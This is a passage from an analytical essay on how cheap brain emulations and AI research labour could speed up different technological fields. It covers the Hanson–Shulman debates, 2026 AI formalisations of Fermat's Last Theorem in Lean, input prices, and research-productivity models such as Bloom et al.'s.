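since *h* × *e* is the number of researchers at work. Shulman left open how *e* depends on *s*, and the outcome turns on it. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If *e* rises only with the square root of *s*, each doubling of knowledge needs twice as much work as the last, but the workforce has grown by a factor of only 1.41, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. If *e* rises faster than *s*, the doublings come closer and closer together.

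He added that ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling would cause an immediate explosion of progress. The equation supports only a large, temporary burst. In the square-root case, ten times the hardware makes the next doubling ten times faster, but the pace returns to its old level once knowledge has grown 100-fold and efficiency tenfold. A self-sustaining explosion requires *e* to rise faster than *s*. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is about an even chance of such feedback in AI software, but their estimate draws on data about ordinary software, and nobody has data on emulations.

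Whichever case holds, the feedback sets emulation software apart from other fields that consist mainly of thought. Cheaper emulations lead to more emulation engineers, as do cheaper chips, while a new theorem in number theory does not lead to more number theorists. Cheaper emulations would also help every other field, since running an emulated chemist would take less hardware too, but emulation software researchers make the discoveries themselves and can use them at once.

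Hanson thought that Shulman's post contained "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a firm selling emulations makes profits, but anyone else with money can also invest in research. The firm doesn't get its own emulations cheaply either, he said, because it gives up the rent it could have earned on each one it keeps for research. Yudkowsky answered that the firm with the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research. Shulman added that as long as only one firm knew how to make emulations cheaply, it would earn far more from each dollar of research than its rivals.

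The debate was about whether one firm could leave the others behind, and Hanson's objection has some force there. It doesn't count against a whole field pulling ahead, because every firm might choose to put its emulations to work on emulation software. Owners would give up rent by doing this, so they would stop adding engineers to emulation software once another engineer could earn them as much elsewhere.

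In the comments, Shulman argued for conventional AI by asking Hanson to suppose that he could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. Could he really not build a superhuman AI within a month? The studying would require a speed of about 110,000 times human, and the month would contain 83 million years of work. At the illustrative price of one dollar per subjective hour, that month would cost about 730 billion dollars, less than one percent of the world's current annual output. A million mega-ems, the workforce that Hanson later dismissed as enormously expensive, would cost a thousand times as much. Shulman's version is therefore much harder to dismiss as too expensive, provided that someone has already built hardware for a million kilo-ems. But it doesn't establish how much AI progress 83 million years of thought would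 produce.

### Inspecting and varying emulated brains

In his question to Hanson, Shulman also suggested that emulated AI researchers could experiment on working brain emulations to learn how human minds work, then use what they learned to write AI. This would give AI an advantage over fields such as mathematics and metallurgy, whose researchers would learn nothing about their subjects from studying a copied brain.

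Hanson doubted that this would help much, comparing the brain to a stranger's tangled code. Salamon makes the same comparison but is more hopeful. She argues that people could improve brains the way evolution did, by trying variations without understanding them. They could alter an emulation's biology or education, test the result, and copy any version that worked.

An emulation would allow much cleaner experiments than a living brain. A researcher could start two copies from the same saved state, change one connection in one of them and give both the same task. If everything else stayed the same, any difference in performance would come from that change. The researcher could then reset both copies and try another. The experiments could also be quick, because a kilo-em lives through a year in less than nine hours. A school could test a thousand ways of teaching algebra for a subjective year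 each and have the results by the next morning. Salamon acknowledges that moral objections might prevent some of this work, but Hanson saw nothing obviously unethical in experiments on a willing emulation.

Trial and error of this kind can produce a better emulation without anyone learning why it is better. Hanson relied on this possibility when he predicted huge savings from cutting corners. Yudkowsky objected that anyone able to make emulations a thousand times cheaper without driving them insane could also upgrade them. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed, so much of the saving would come from removing the excess.

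But researchers can also learn by leaving things out. If an emulation still reasons normally after they remove some feature of its cells, normal reasoning doesn't depend on that feature. Repeating this many times might reduce the brain to a much smaller model that is easier to study. Hanson's comparison with code is most convincing if programmers can only read the code. Programmers who take over a tangled program also run it and break it on purpose to see what fails, and they usually learn how it works eventually. They still may not learn how to write a better program from scratch, and the smallest brain model that can reason might be as tangled as the full one.

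Inspecting emulations would therefore probably help AI research somewhat, and more than Hanson's comparison suggests. Any claim about whether the help would exceed his factor of two is a guess. Studying emulations was clearly not essential to AI's progress so far, because developers had none to study.

The gain is easier to see in neuroscience, psychology and education. Today these fields need living subjects, who are slow, expensive and different from one another. With emulations, many of their experiments would run on identical copies, as fast as the hardware allowed. These fields could then move from the slow group to the fast one, though someone would still have to check that findings from emulations held for living brains.

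### Computer-checked mathematics in 2026

The closest evidence on cheap research labour comes from conventional AI. In 2026, dozens of copies of the AI model Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the job took 11 days, although it had been expected to take years. The agents wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, which about a hundred mathematicians originally proved in about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which finished in 24 days.

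Emulations could in principle match these times. If a person can write 100 lines of Lean a day for 250 days a year, 13 million lines would take them 520 years. A kilo-em lives through about 30 years in 11 days, so eighteen of them could finish in that time if they divided the work perfectly.

These results fit the prediction that mathematics would speed up sharply, but they are an imperfect test of it. Nobody gave the same amount of AI labour to a field full of slow experiments for comparison, and companies tend to publicise their successes. Both projects also started from proofs that people had already found, although the agents had to do more than copy them. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* reports that the project found a problem in one published argument and worked around it. Anthropic also mentions recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis that produced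 new mathematics. But the 11 and 24 days are times for checking known results, which took decades to discover.

A more basic difficulty is that AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer. Lean checks whether each step of a proof is valid, so an agent can fail thousands of times without taking up anyone's attention. A programmer can likewise test software by running it. The 2026 results could therefore mean that fields that consist mostly of thinking move fastest, or that fields with automatic checking do. Both explanations predict fast progress in mathematics and programming, but they differ on theoretical economics, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect to advance quickly. It consists mostly of thinking, but no program can check whether a model captures what matters about a real market.

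Emulations would have human strengths instead. They could judge whether a vague question was worth asking, draw on experience that nobody had written down, and keep track of a long project. In their first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude's agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded only after Anthropic moved them to a platform that kept a map of all the theorems. But emulations would probably be worse than AI at writing millions of lines of tedious formal code. Fields with automatic checking should therefore have less of an advantage in an economy of emulations than they had in the AI results of 2026, and fields that rely on judgement should do better.

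Emulations could also check proofs the way humans do, only faster. After Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles took another year to repair it. Kilo-ems working at the same subjective pace would find the gap in about an hour and a half and repair it in nine hours.

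## The case that cheap and dear inputs choose the winners

A field that could advance quickly may still advance slowly if nobody gains much by paying for the research. Emulations would change which research is worth paying for, because they would make thinking far cheaper while many other inputs stayed near their old prices.

| Input | After emulations arrive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Much cheaper | Competition between copies pushes wages close to the cost of hardware |
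| Additional skilled workers | Much cheaper | An owner can copy someone who already does the job well |
| Training | Much cheaper per worker | One emulation learns the job, and every later copy already knows it |
| Calendar time | Dearer | Money could earn far more elsewhere in a day, and a kilo-em lives through 2.7 years |
| Signal delay | Dearer | Minds run faster, but light does not |
| Transport of goods | Dearer | Trucks and ships seem a thousand times slower to a kilo-em |
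| Cooling | Dearer | Densely packed hardware gives off a great deal of heat |
| Serial computing speed | Dearer | Adding processors is easier than making one processor faster |

"Dearer" here means more expensive relative to thought. A $20 delivery costs as much as six minutes of an engineer's work at $200 an hour, or 20 hours of an emulation's work at $1 an hour.

Hanson predicts how such prices would affect a range of technologies. Some of his predictions concern invention, which improves on the best anyone can do, and others concern adoption, the wider use of methods engineers already know. For example, if land gets more expensive, builders put up taller towers even if nobody has learned anything new about building them. As a rough test, a prediction concerns adoption if an engineer from before the emulations, told the new prices, could have built the thing straight away. Adoption alone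 doesn't change how fast a field advances relative to others, although people often improve a technology once they use it widely.

### Hardware for running emulations

Emulated workers would earn little more than it costs to run them, so cheaper hardware would make nearly all labour cheaper. *Variations*, a late chapter of *The Age of Em*, predicts that wages would fall with the cost of computing, and that the emulated population, weighted by speed, would grow faster than the economy. If the economy doubles while the cost of running an emulation halves, the same share of income buys four times as much thinking.

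Hardware would therefore be an enormous market. Suppose wages make up 70 percent of world income and half of wages are spent on hardware. A design that did the same work for 10 percent less would then save 3.5 percent of world income.

Hanson expects the hardware to be digital, highly parallel, tolerant of faults and specialised for emulation. Specialisation would be profitable because most workers would be copies of about a thousand people, so a firm could spread the cost of designing a chip over a vast number of similar minds. He also considers a variation on his main scenario in which hardware is built for a single clan, meaning all the copies of one person.

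These are predictions about chips that nobody has designed yet. A bigger market raises the reward for better hardware without making the physics easier, and Hanson himself expected computer hardware to lose some of its past lead over other technologies. Specialisation might also give one large gain and leave later progress no faster than before.

### Parallel computing

A parallel computer divides a job among many processors. Serial computing does the steps in order, each using the result of the one before. Brain emulation suits parallel hardware because the brain's cells all work at the same time.

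*Variations* predicts that the cost of parallel computing would fall faster than that of serial computing or of tools that aren't computers. Workplaces would then shift towards emulated minds and parallel software. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human mind, would already find serial programs painfully slow, since a one-second run would feel like about 17 minutes.

The price gap would also widen over time. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, the price of parallel computing falls by half and the price of serial computing falls by a tenth. After five doublings, an hour of emulated thought would cost about 3 percent of its original price and a serial calculation would cost 59 percent, so the calculation would be 19 times as expensive relative to thought as it was at the start. In a talk about the book, Hanson said that emulations would respond by doing more and more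 things "in their own head".

The price forecast concerns invention, but the shift in workplaces would be adoption, and emulations would speed up a divergence between parallel and serial computing that had already begun. In *Spending Moore's Dividend*, Larus (2008) reported that processor performance had grown by 40 to 50 percent a year for three decades. He thought multicore chips, which put several processors on one chip, marked the end of improvements in serial performance.

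### Software written for performance

Programmers often accept slower programs to get code that is easier to write and maintain. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives languages such as Java and Python as examples. These languages automate tasks such as memory management, which often makes programs slower. Companies chose them because they valued correct, capable software more than performance, and because steadily improving processors masked the slowdown.

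Hanson expects cheap programmers to reverse this trend. Suppose a team could halve the hardware a program needs by spending 4,000 extra hours on it. At 100 dollars an hour, the work costs 400,000 dollars and is worthwhile only for a program with a very large hardware bill. At one dollar an hour, it costs 4,000 dollars and is worthwhile for programs with hardware bills a hundredth as large.

In the talk, Hanson called this "a back to the future moment", because programmers would return to older habits. It would happen once, because emulated programmers and the parallel computers they use would afterwards get cheaper together, and the balance between labour and hardware would stay about the same. Programmers would mainly be adopting an old craft, which might make existing programs run much faster but would not keep speeding them up.

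The reversal probably has limits. Abstraction, which hides the details of one part of a program from the rest, saves on wages, but it also lets a programmer work on one part without keeping the whole system in mind. That would still help emulations, because they would have human memories. The National Academies point out that compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, handle low-level details better than most programmers do. The first move away from hand-written machine code made programs faster, so even very cheap programmers would have little reason to return to it.

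Copying and speed could also change how software is designed. Hanson imagines a designer who conceives a large system and then splits into copies, each working out part of the detail. The result could be larger and more coherent than anything a human team designs today. A very fast programmer could also devote a subjective lifetime to one system. A kilo-em would do fifty years of work in 18 days.

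### Cooling and reversible computing

Ordinary computers constantly erase information, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, expected chips to reach that level around 2035. After that, only reversible computing, which rarely erases anything, could further reduce the energy used per calculation. Reversible chips have to switch gradually, and the energy they use per operation is roughly proportional to their speed.

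The best speed depends on two prices. Let *p* be the cost of renting one processor for an hour, and *q* the cost of powering and cooling it for an hour at a speed of 1. At speed *s*, it performs *s* times as many operations, each using *s* times as much energy, so the power and cooling bill is *q* × *s*². For *N* processors,

total cost = *N* × (*p* + *q* × *s*²)

computing done = *N* × *s*

cost per unit of computing = *p*/*s* + *q* × *s*

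Slower processors save energy, but the owner has to rent more of them. The cost per unit is lowest at *s* = √(*p*/*q*), where the owner spends as much on power and cooling as on hardware. The lowest cost is 2√(*pq*).

FirstPrinciples quotes Earley, a founder of a company developing reversible chips, as saying that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its energy use to a quarter, so twice as many chips do the same work for half the energy. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that chips might need less cooling if they run slowly enough.

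By the same formula, cutting either *p* or *q* to a quarter halves the cost of computing, so a fourfold improvement in power and cooling would save as much as a fourfold improvement in chips. Even so, Hanson expects cooling pipe technology to be more stable than computer or energy technology. Pushing cool fluid past the hardware is already the best method on a large scale, and he finds it hard to imagine a replacement.

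His cities would devote about half their volume to pipes, some bringing in slurries of ice and others carrying away nearly boiling water. Branching networks of pipes would let these cities grow very large, because each time a city doubled in volume, the share taken up by pipes would rise by only the same fixed amount. Cooling would be a huge industry, but it would mostly use existing technology more widely rather than develop new technology.

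Reversible computing needs much more invention. Sandia National Laboratories (2023) concluded that CMOS, the standard chip technology, might still become several orders of magnitude more efficient, but only if designers aggressively applied reversible principles. The principles are known, so the remaining work is to turn them into chips people would want to buy.

But slow switching is poorly suited to fast minds. A kilo-em has only about a tenth of a microsecond for each step of its brain model. A one-gigahertz processor completes 100 cycles in that time. If its owner slowed it tenfold to save energy, it would complete only ten, and extra processors could not help with steps that have to happen in order. The fastest emulations might have to forgo some of the energy savings. A subjective hour of their thought would then cost more than one of slower thought, and Hanson's rule that cost rises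 in proportion to speed would not hold for them.

### Buildings and equipment that do not last

Fast growth makes income in the distant future less valuable today. Hanson assumes that if the economy doubled every month, invested money would too. Suppose a building would earn the same rent forever. If invested money doubles *d* times a year, the rent after the first year makes up 2^(−*d*) of the building's present value. That share is 0.02 percent at one doubling a month, 50 percent at one a year, and about 95 percent at one every 15 years.

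An owner in the first of these economies would have almost no reason to pay for walls that last a decade. Hanson expects builders to assemble modular units quickly, link them into a lattice that resists wind, and accept less protection from earthquakes. Machines would also be less durable, and disposable products would become more attractive.

Most of this is adoption, since builders already know how to make modular and flimsy things. But building fast enough for the economy to double every month would take a lot of invention. The prediction is much weaker if the economy doubles once a year, because half the building's value then comes from later years.

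Hanson also expects reversible manufacturing, in which owners spend about as much on powering and cooling factories as on renting them. This would be an invention, but fast growth would partly work against it. When money doubles quickly, every machine costs more to rent, which raises *p*. The best speed, √(*p*/*q*), rises too, so factories and computers would run faster and save less energy.

### Production close to the customer

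A one-day delivery takes 2.7 subjective years for a kilo-em. Suppose a kilo-em engineer whose hardware costs 1,000 dollars per calendar hour needs a part to continue a project. A distant factory sells the part for 1,000 dollars and delivers it in a day. A nearby workshop can supply it in an hour, which is still six subjective weeks.

If the engineer keeps running and has nothing else to do, waiting for the factory's part costs 24,000 dollars and waiting for the workshop's part costs 1,000. The engineer should be willing to pay up to 23,000 dollars more for the workshop's part, which would make its total price 24 times the factory's. An emulation running at human speed, which costs one dollar an hour, would pay at most 23 dollars more.

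But the engineer could also pause. Grace's distinction between computing and memory implies that a stopped emulation needs only storage for its state, so waiting mainly delays the project. For a finished project worth 100,000 dollars, a 23-hour delay costs about 2,200 dollars if money doubles every month, about 180 if it doubles every year, and about 12 at today's growth rate. Nearby production is still worth much more in a fast-growing economy, but for an engineer who can pause, the premium comes from economic growth, not the speed of the engineer's mind.

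Hanson predicts very local production. At first, firms would place existing machines closer to their customers. The premium on local production would also reward inventors of small factories that can make many kinds of part, since a neighbourhood has no room for a specialised plant for each kind.

Emulations that do physical work would also want small tools. A body feels natural when its limbs respond about as fast as the mind controlling them, and smaller limbs move faster. The book's *Introduction* puts the natural height of a kilo-em's robotic body at two millimetres. The few emulations that needed such bodies would create a market for machinery that engineers would largely have to invent.

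### Transport and space travel

Signals cross distances much faster than goods do, yet they too would limit fast minds. A human reacts in about a tenth of a second, long enough for light to travel 15,000 kilometres and back. At *s* times human speed, two emulations can meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay if they are within about

15,000 / *s* kilometres

of each other. The limit is roughly 1,000 kilometres at 16 times human speed, 15 kilometres for kilo-ems and 15 metres for mega-ems. Engineers can remove delays in equipment, but they cannot make light faster, so emulations would have to live close together.

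*Variations* also predicts that communication would become more expensive relative to computing and memory, which would reduce travel and meetings. *Em Scale Economies* argues that cities could nevertheless grow larger than ours, because emulations would avoid commuting congestion. Demand for commuter vehicles would fall for the same reason. All these predictions concern how much things would be used, not how fast technologies would advance.

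The effect on goods transport is less clear, because trucks and ships are far from a physical limit. If a day's delay is expensive, customers have a reason to buy locally, but inventors also have a reason to build faster vehicles. The outcome depends on how easily customers can do without distant goods. A local workshop can make a part from a design sent as data, but iron ore has to be physically moved, so better ways of moving it might become more valuable.

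Space travel would mean giving up large investment returns. If a trip to Mars takes a year and money doubles every month, the money spent on the trip could have grown about 4,100-fold at home. It would have grown only twofold if money doubled every year, and by less than 5 percent at today's growth rate. A kilo-em on board would face a thousand subjective years of travel, but it could pause to skip them, so the lost return is the greater obstacle. According to the *Introduction*, the whole era of emulations will last perhaps a year or two, so travellers might arrive after it had ended. Hanson predicts that people would lose interest in such trips, which would shrink the market for rocket research, although rockets might be no harder to improve.

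### Changes to emulated minds

*Variations* predicts an early burst of invention, in which researchers explore possible tweaks to emulated minds and find useful ones. The set of possible tweaks would then grow slowly and perhaps add little value. Later gains would come partly from adoption, as employers learned which clans were best at which jobs and hired more of them.

The reward for better minds would stay very large. A tweak that let every emulation do a tenth more work on the same hardware would be worth about as much as hardware that cost a tenth less. Yet Hanson expects hardware to keep getting cheaper while progress on minds nearly stops. Prices give researchers a reason to improve both, and he forecasts different rates of progress only because he thinks brains are too hard to redesign. Someone who thought that experiments on copied brains would soon reveal how they work would expect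 minds to improve quickly, given the same prices.

### Consistency with constant relative rates

In his argument about AI, Hanson assumed that emulations would speed up every field by about the same factor. But here he predicts a burst in one technology, a reversal in another and a loss of interest in a third.

Much of the conflict is only apparent. Parallel computing was already improving faster than serial computing, and it can keep doing so without any change in relative rates. Predictions about pipes, modular buildings and software habits are mostly about adoption, which can change what an economy looks like without changing how fast any field improves.

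In some cases, the new prices still give a reason to expect that past rates of progress will be a poor guide. Tweaks to emulated minds have no past rate, because nobody can make them yet. Reversible chips would advance quickly if conventional chips stopped improving and the largest industry in the world needed a replacement. Research on durable materials and rockets might lose much of its funding.

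Hanson could keep his default as a claim about broad fields, within which such changes partly cancel out. Suppose building materials are either long-lasting or quick-setting, and both kinds improve equally fast today. If emulations speed up research on long-lasting materials 60-fold and on quick-setting ones 300-fold, the average speed-up is 180-fold, as in Hanson's AI example. Building materials as a whole then keep their relative rate if other fields also speed up 180-fold. But quick-setting materials would improve five times as fast as long-lasting ones, so the average would mislead a builder choosing between them.

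## How much progress extra research labour buys

Cheap emulations would let owners put far more researchers to work on any field they chose. How much the field sped up would depend on what each extra researcher added. Economists usually describe this with a formula:

*g* = *c* × *S*^a × *A*^(−b)

Here *g* is the field's annual rate of improvement, *S* is its research labour, and *A* is its current level of performance, such as transistors per chip or bushels of corn per acre. The constant *c* sets how productive the field's research is in general.

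The exponent *a* measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers improve the field twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they improve it only 41 percent faster, for example because some repeat each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, each doubling of performance halves the rate at which the same researchers can improve the field, and if it is 3, each doubling cuts that rate to an eighth.

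For example, suppose a field with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 improves by 10 percent a year. If the number of researchers quadruples, the field improves by 20 percent a year at first, but the rate falls back to 10 percent by the time its performance has doubled.

The formula leaves out innovation outside formal research and physical waiting time, so it fits fields that consist mostly of thinking best.

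### A sudden jump in research labour

Suppose emulations multiply a field's research labour by *k* overnight. The field's performance has not changed yet, so *c* and *A* cancel when we divide the new rate of progress by the old one, and the field speeds up by a factor of *k*^a. This factor is derived from the model, not measured. With *k* = 100, the field speeds up 10-fold if *a* is 0.5 and about 32-fold if *a* is 0.75. The same hundredfold increase in labour could therefore change the ratio between two fields' rates of progress by a factor of about three.

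The burst of progress fades as performance rises and ideas get harder to find. If research labour goes back to growing at its old pace, the field eventually does too, but its performance stays *k*^(a/b) times as high as it would otherwise have been.

The exponent *a* applies to adding researchers who work in parallel, not to making each researcher faster. Suppose a field replaces each of its researchers with a kilo-em. The team then does a thousand years of work per calendar year, with no more duplication per subjective year than before, so the field improves a thousand times as fast if it never has to wait for anything. Hiring a thousand times as many human-speed emulations would cost the same but would speed the field up only 32-fold if *a* is 0.5. Faster minds would speed up every field of pure thought by the same factor, whatever its *a*, which is a reason to expect those fields' relative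 rates of progress to stay constant.

### Steady growth in research labour

Now suppose research labour grows at a steady rate *n*. Its growth pushes the field's rate of improvement up by *a* × *n* a year, while harder ideas pull it down by *b* × *g*. The rate stops changing when these are equal, so the field settles at

*g* = *a* × *n* / *b*

The model also implies that if research labour grows at the same rate, *n*, in two fields, the ratio of their long-run rates of progress doesn't depend on *n*. If emulations multiplied *n* by 200, each field would eventually improve 200 times as fast as before. This result gives strong theoretical support to Hanson's assumption that relative rates of progress stay constant.

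The model also supports Hanson's assumption if fields differ only in *b*. Suppose two fields have the same *a*, start from their steady rates, and get the same increases in research labour. Then *b* × *g* starts at the same value in both and changes in the same way, so the ratio between their rates stays constant, even during a burst. Hanson's assumption can therefore hold even if some fields run out of ideas faster than others. It fails if fields differ in *a*, or if owners increase research labour more in some fields than in others.

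When *a* differs between fields, the long run may come too late to support Hanson's argument. Suppose research labour had been growing by 4 percent a year and starts to double every month. It is then growing about 212 times as fast, and a field's rate of improvement has to rise by the same factor to reach its new steady rate. With no initial jump in research labour, a field with *a* = 0.75 needs about 10 doublings to reach even half that rate, and a field with *a* = 0.5 needs about 15. A hundredfold jump at the start shortens these to about 3 and 9. Hanson's example of an era of emulations lasts ten doublings, so fields with different returns could speed up by different factors for much of it.

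### Estimates for chips, crops and medicine

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated *b* for several fields. They measured research labour by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, and assumed that *a* is 1. They divided the yearly fall in research productivity, meaning improvement per researcher, by the yearly rate of improvement. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while the number of transistors grew by 35 percent, so *b* is 7/35, or 0.2.

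The last column of the table is calculated from their estimates. It shows how much more research labour a field needs to keep improving at the same percentage rate after its performance has doubled.

| Field | Period | *b* | Research labour needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| US listed firms, by sales | three decades | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
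| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 6.3 | 79 times |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6.8 | 111 times |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 7.2 | 147 times |

The crop figures count only research on better seeds. Adding research on pests and weeds lowers the figure for corn to 4.5, soybeans to 3.8 and wheat to 3.7. The figure for cotton drops to −0.9, which would mean that ideas got easier to find. The crop estimates are only rough, since one decision about what to count changes them this much.

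Bloom and colleagues gave no *b* for medicine because they measured its progress in years of life instead of percentages. They found that each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The number had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so research does not always get harder from the start.

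Chips have the lowest *b* in the table, even though each doubling now takes far more research than it used to. Chip research got harder quickly because chips improved quickly, and firms kept adding researchers because demand for better chips was strong.

This gives a rough check on whether relative rates of progress stay constant. Transistor counts grew about 23 times as fast as the productivity of the US economy. If research labour had grown equally fast in both, the ratio of the two *b* values implies that transistor counts would have grown about 17 times as fast. Part of the gap therefore came from faster growth in research labour for chips, and the ratio would fall by about a quarter if emulations made research labour grow at the same rate everywhere.

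A low *b* would matter more for the hardware that runs emulations, because cheaper chips lead to more researchers, as in Shulman's feedback loop. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* illustrates this with robot inventors. Each step of progress is twice as hard as the last but lets the economy build ten times as many robots, so the next step takes a fifth as long.

In the research formula, if *S* rises in proportion to *A*, progress in the field speeds up when *a* is greater than *b*. The estimates for chips meet this condition by a wide margin, while those for the whole economy do not. This is a reason to expect emulation hardware to advance faster than other technologies, provided that its cost per emulation falls as easily as transistor counts rose.

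### Disputes over the estimates

The field estimates come from decades in which research labour grew fairly steadily, and such data can be used to estimate little more than the ratio *a*/*b*. A field that responds weakly to extra researchers and one whose ideas run out quickly can produce the same record. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the published article by Bloom and colleagues puts *b* for the economy at 3.1 if *a* is 1 and at 2.4 if *a* is 0.75. The ratio hardly changes, from 0.32 to 0.31, but a hundredfold jump in research labour would speed up progress 100-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second. The estimates are therefore much more useful for the long run than for the first months after emulations arrive.

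Critics also dispute how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that the chip estimates assume each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. Under that assumption, research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose 64,197-fold. The critics also object that the medical estimates use fixed amounts while the crop estimates use percentages, even though crop yields grew roughly linearly.

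This undermines the claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere. It weakens the formula less, because the formula predicts the same growth in transistors whichever definition we choose. But it makes comparisons between fields less reliable. For example, if a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its transistor count, measuring usefulness instead of transistors halves the rate of improvement and doubles *b*.

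Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues compare each year's progress with the number of researchers that year. In agriculture, research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity for many years and gradually loses its value. A sudden jump in research labour might therefore do little at first, even if it eventually achieved a great deal.

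*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the latest challenge. It uses 45 years of patents from all US firms and finds that firms get more ideas per dollar. The percentage rise in patents that goes with a given percentage rise in research input stayed flat or rose over that time, which is the closest of these findings to a measurement of *a*. Firms' average growth weakened after accounting for growth in their patents. EIG argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding many artificial researchers would remedy slow growth, but if the problem lies elsewhere, those researchers may produce plenty of ideas without much growth. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can file more of them without inventing more.

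Nintil mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that applied Bloom and colleagues' method to firms in Germany and China and found the same decline as in the United States. Nintil thinks the general question is too broad to be useful, and that anyone who wants faster progress has to look at what is holding up each field.

### How much researchers lose by working in parallel

Hanson's claim that progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers corresponds to *a* = 0.5. In his post on Overcoming Bias, he says people have measured this in some cases, but he doesn't name the cases. His comparison of countries is weak evidence about the exponent in any one field. A square root measured over decades could reflect ideas becoming harder to find as well as crowding among researchers.

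Bloom and colleagues see no consensus on the value of *a* and try 0.75 as an alternative to 1. They expect larger losses when research labour doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, because a sudden expansion brings in less talented people and more duplication. They note that Kremer considered values above 1, since researchers can help each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 and cite evidence from Jones and Williams that *a* is above 0.5.

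Emulations would avoid one cause of the loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent crowding arises because the most able people become researchers first, so each expansion lowers average ability. They conclude that *a* should be closer to 1 for AI researchers. The same reasoning applies to emulations, because the millionth copy of an excellent chemist is as able as the first. But a million copies of one chemist may think of the same experiments, so duplication could get worse. Owners could reduce duplication by copying many different people and giving them different training.

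A single exponent may also be the wrong description for very large teams. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard models, a society can speed up progress by adding enough research effort at once, even when returns diminish. In practice, a society may first have to get better at using so much effort at once.

MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula in which this limit appears gradually, with progress rising with the logarithm of research labour. They set it so that small increases have the same effect as with *a* = 0.75. A ten-million-fold increase then speeds up progress only 13-fold, while the ordinary formula gives an initial speed-up of about 180,000-fold with *a* = 0.75, or 3,200-fold with a square-root law. For a doubling of research labour, the three formulas give speed-ups between about 1.4-fold and 1.7-fold, so we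 can hardly tell from ordinary expansions which formula to use for an economy of emulations.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same research formula to estimate that a century of progress in ten years takes a 600-fold rise in research effort. They assume that research labour normally grows by 4 percent a year, and use *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 2.4. The steady rate of progress is then 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. Progress ten times as fast from the first day requires 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research labour. To sustain that pace as ideas get harder to find, research labour has to grow by 40 percent a year, which multiplies it by 29 over the decade. Multiplying the two increases gives about 620. If research labour rises smoothly instead of jumping, it has to double roughly every year and ends up about a thousand times as large.

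The size of the first jump depends on *a*. With a square-root law, the jump is 100-fold and the total is about 2,900, while if *a* is 1, the total is about 290. For each total, *b* is adjusted to fit the same past growth. Extra research labour also adds less and less progress. In the most cautious of MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios, research labour grows ten-million-fold in ten years and yields a little over three centuries of progress.

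The figure of 600 applies to a rise spread over a decade, and making the same progress in less time takes more labour. If research labour starts at today's level and doubles every month along with the economy, the formula with *a* = 0.75 gives a century of progress after about 16 months, when research labour is about 60,000 times as large. Productivity is then only about 3.5 times its starting level, so nearly all of the economy's growth has come from adding workers and machines. Hanson's case in which half of growth comes from inputs would greatly overstate innovation's share here.

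### A million mega-ems

Hanson quotes and rejects the most dramatic argument for one field pulling ahead. Suppose AI research has had a thousand researchers of average quality. Once emulations are cheap, someone could run a million copies of researchers 100 times as good as average, at a million times human speed. That is a hundred billion times as much research, so three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

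The arithmetic is right if progress rises in proportion to research labour. If progress instead rises with the square root of research labour, the speed-up is the square root of a hundred billion, about 316,000, and three centuries of progress take a little over eight hours. That is still far less time than the economy takes to double, so a square-root law alone isn't enough to support Hanson's long era of emulations.

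Hanson also objects to the assumption about quality. Some researchers publish many times more papers than others, but he doubts that young copies of them would publish as much in new areas, since nobody can predict success that well in advance. Without the factor of 100, the time rises to three and a half days.

Harder ideas make a bigger difference. To keep AI advancing at its past rate for three centuries, research labour might have had to grow by 4 percent a year, or about 130,000-fold in total. A team of fixed size has to do the later, harder work without that growth. If it has *k* times the initial research labour, the formula gives

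time needed = (e^(*a* × *n* × *T*) − 1) / (*a* × *n* × *k*^a)

where *T* is the 300 years the work would otherwise have taken and *n* is the continuous growth rate, about 0.039.

| Assumptions | Time for three centuries of progress |
|---|---|
| Progress proportional to research labour | 0.1 seconds |
| Square-root law | 8 hours |
| Square-root law, researchers of average quality | 3.5 days |
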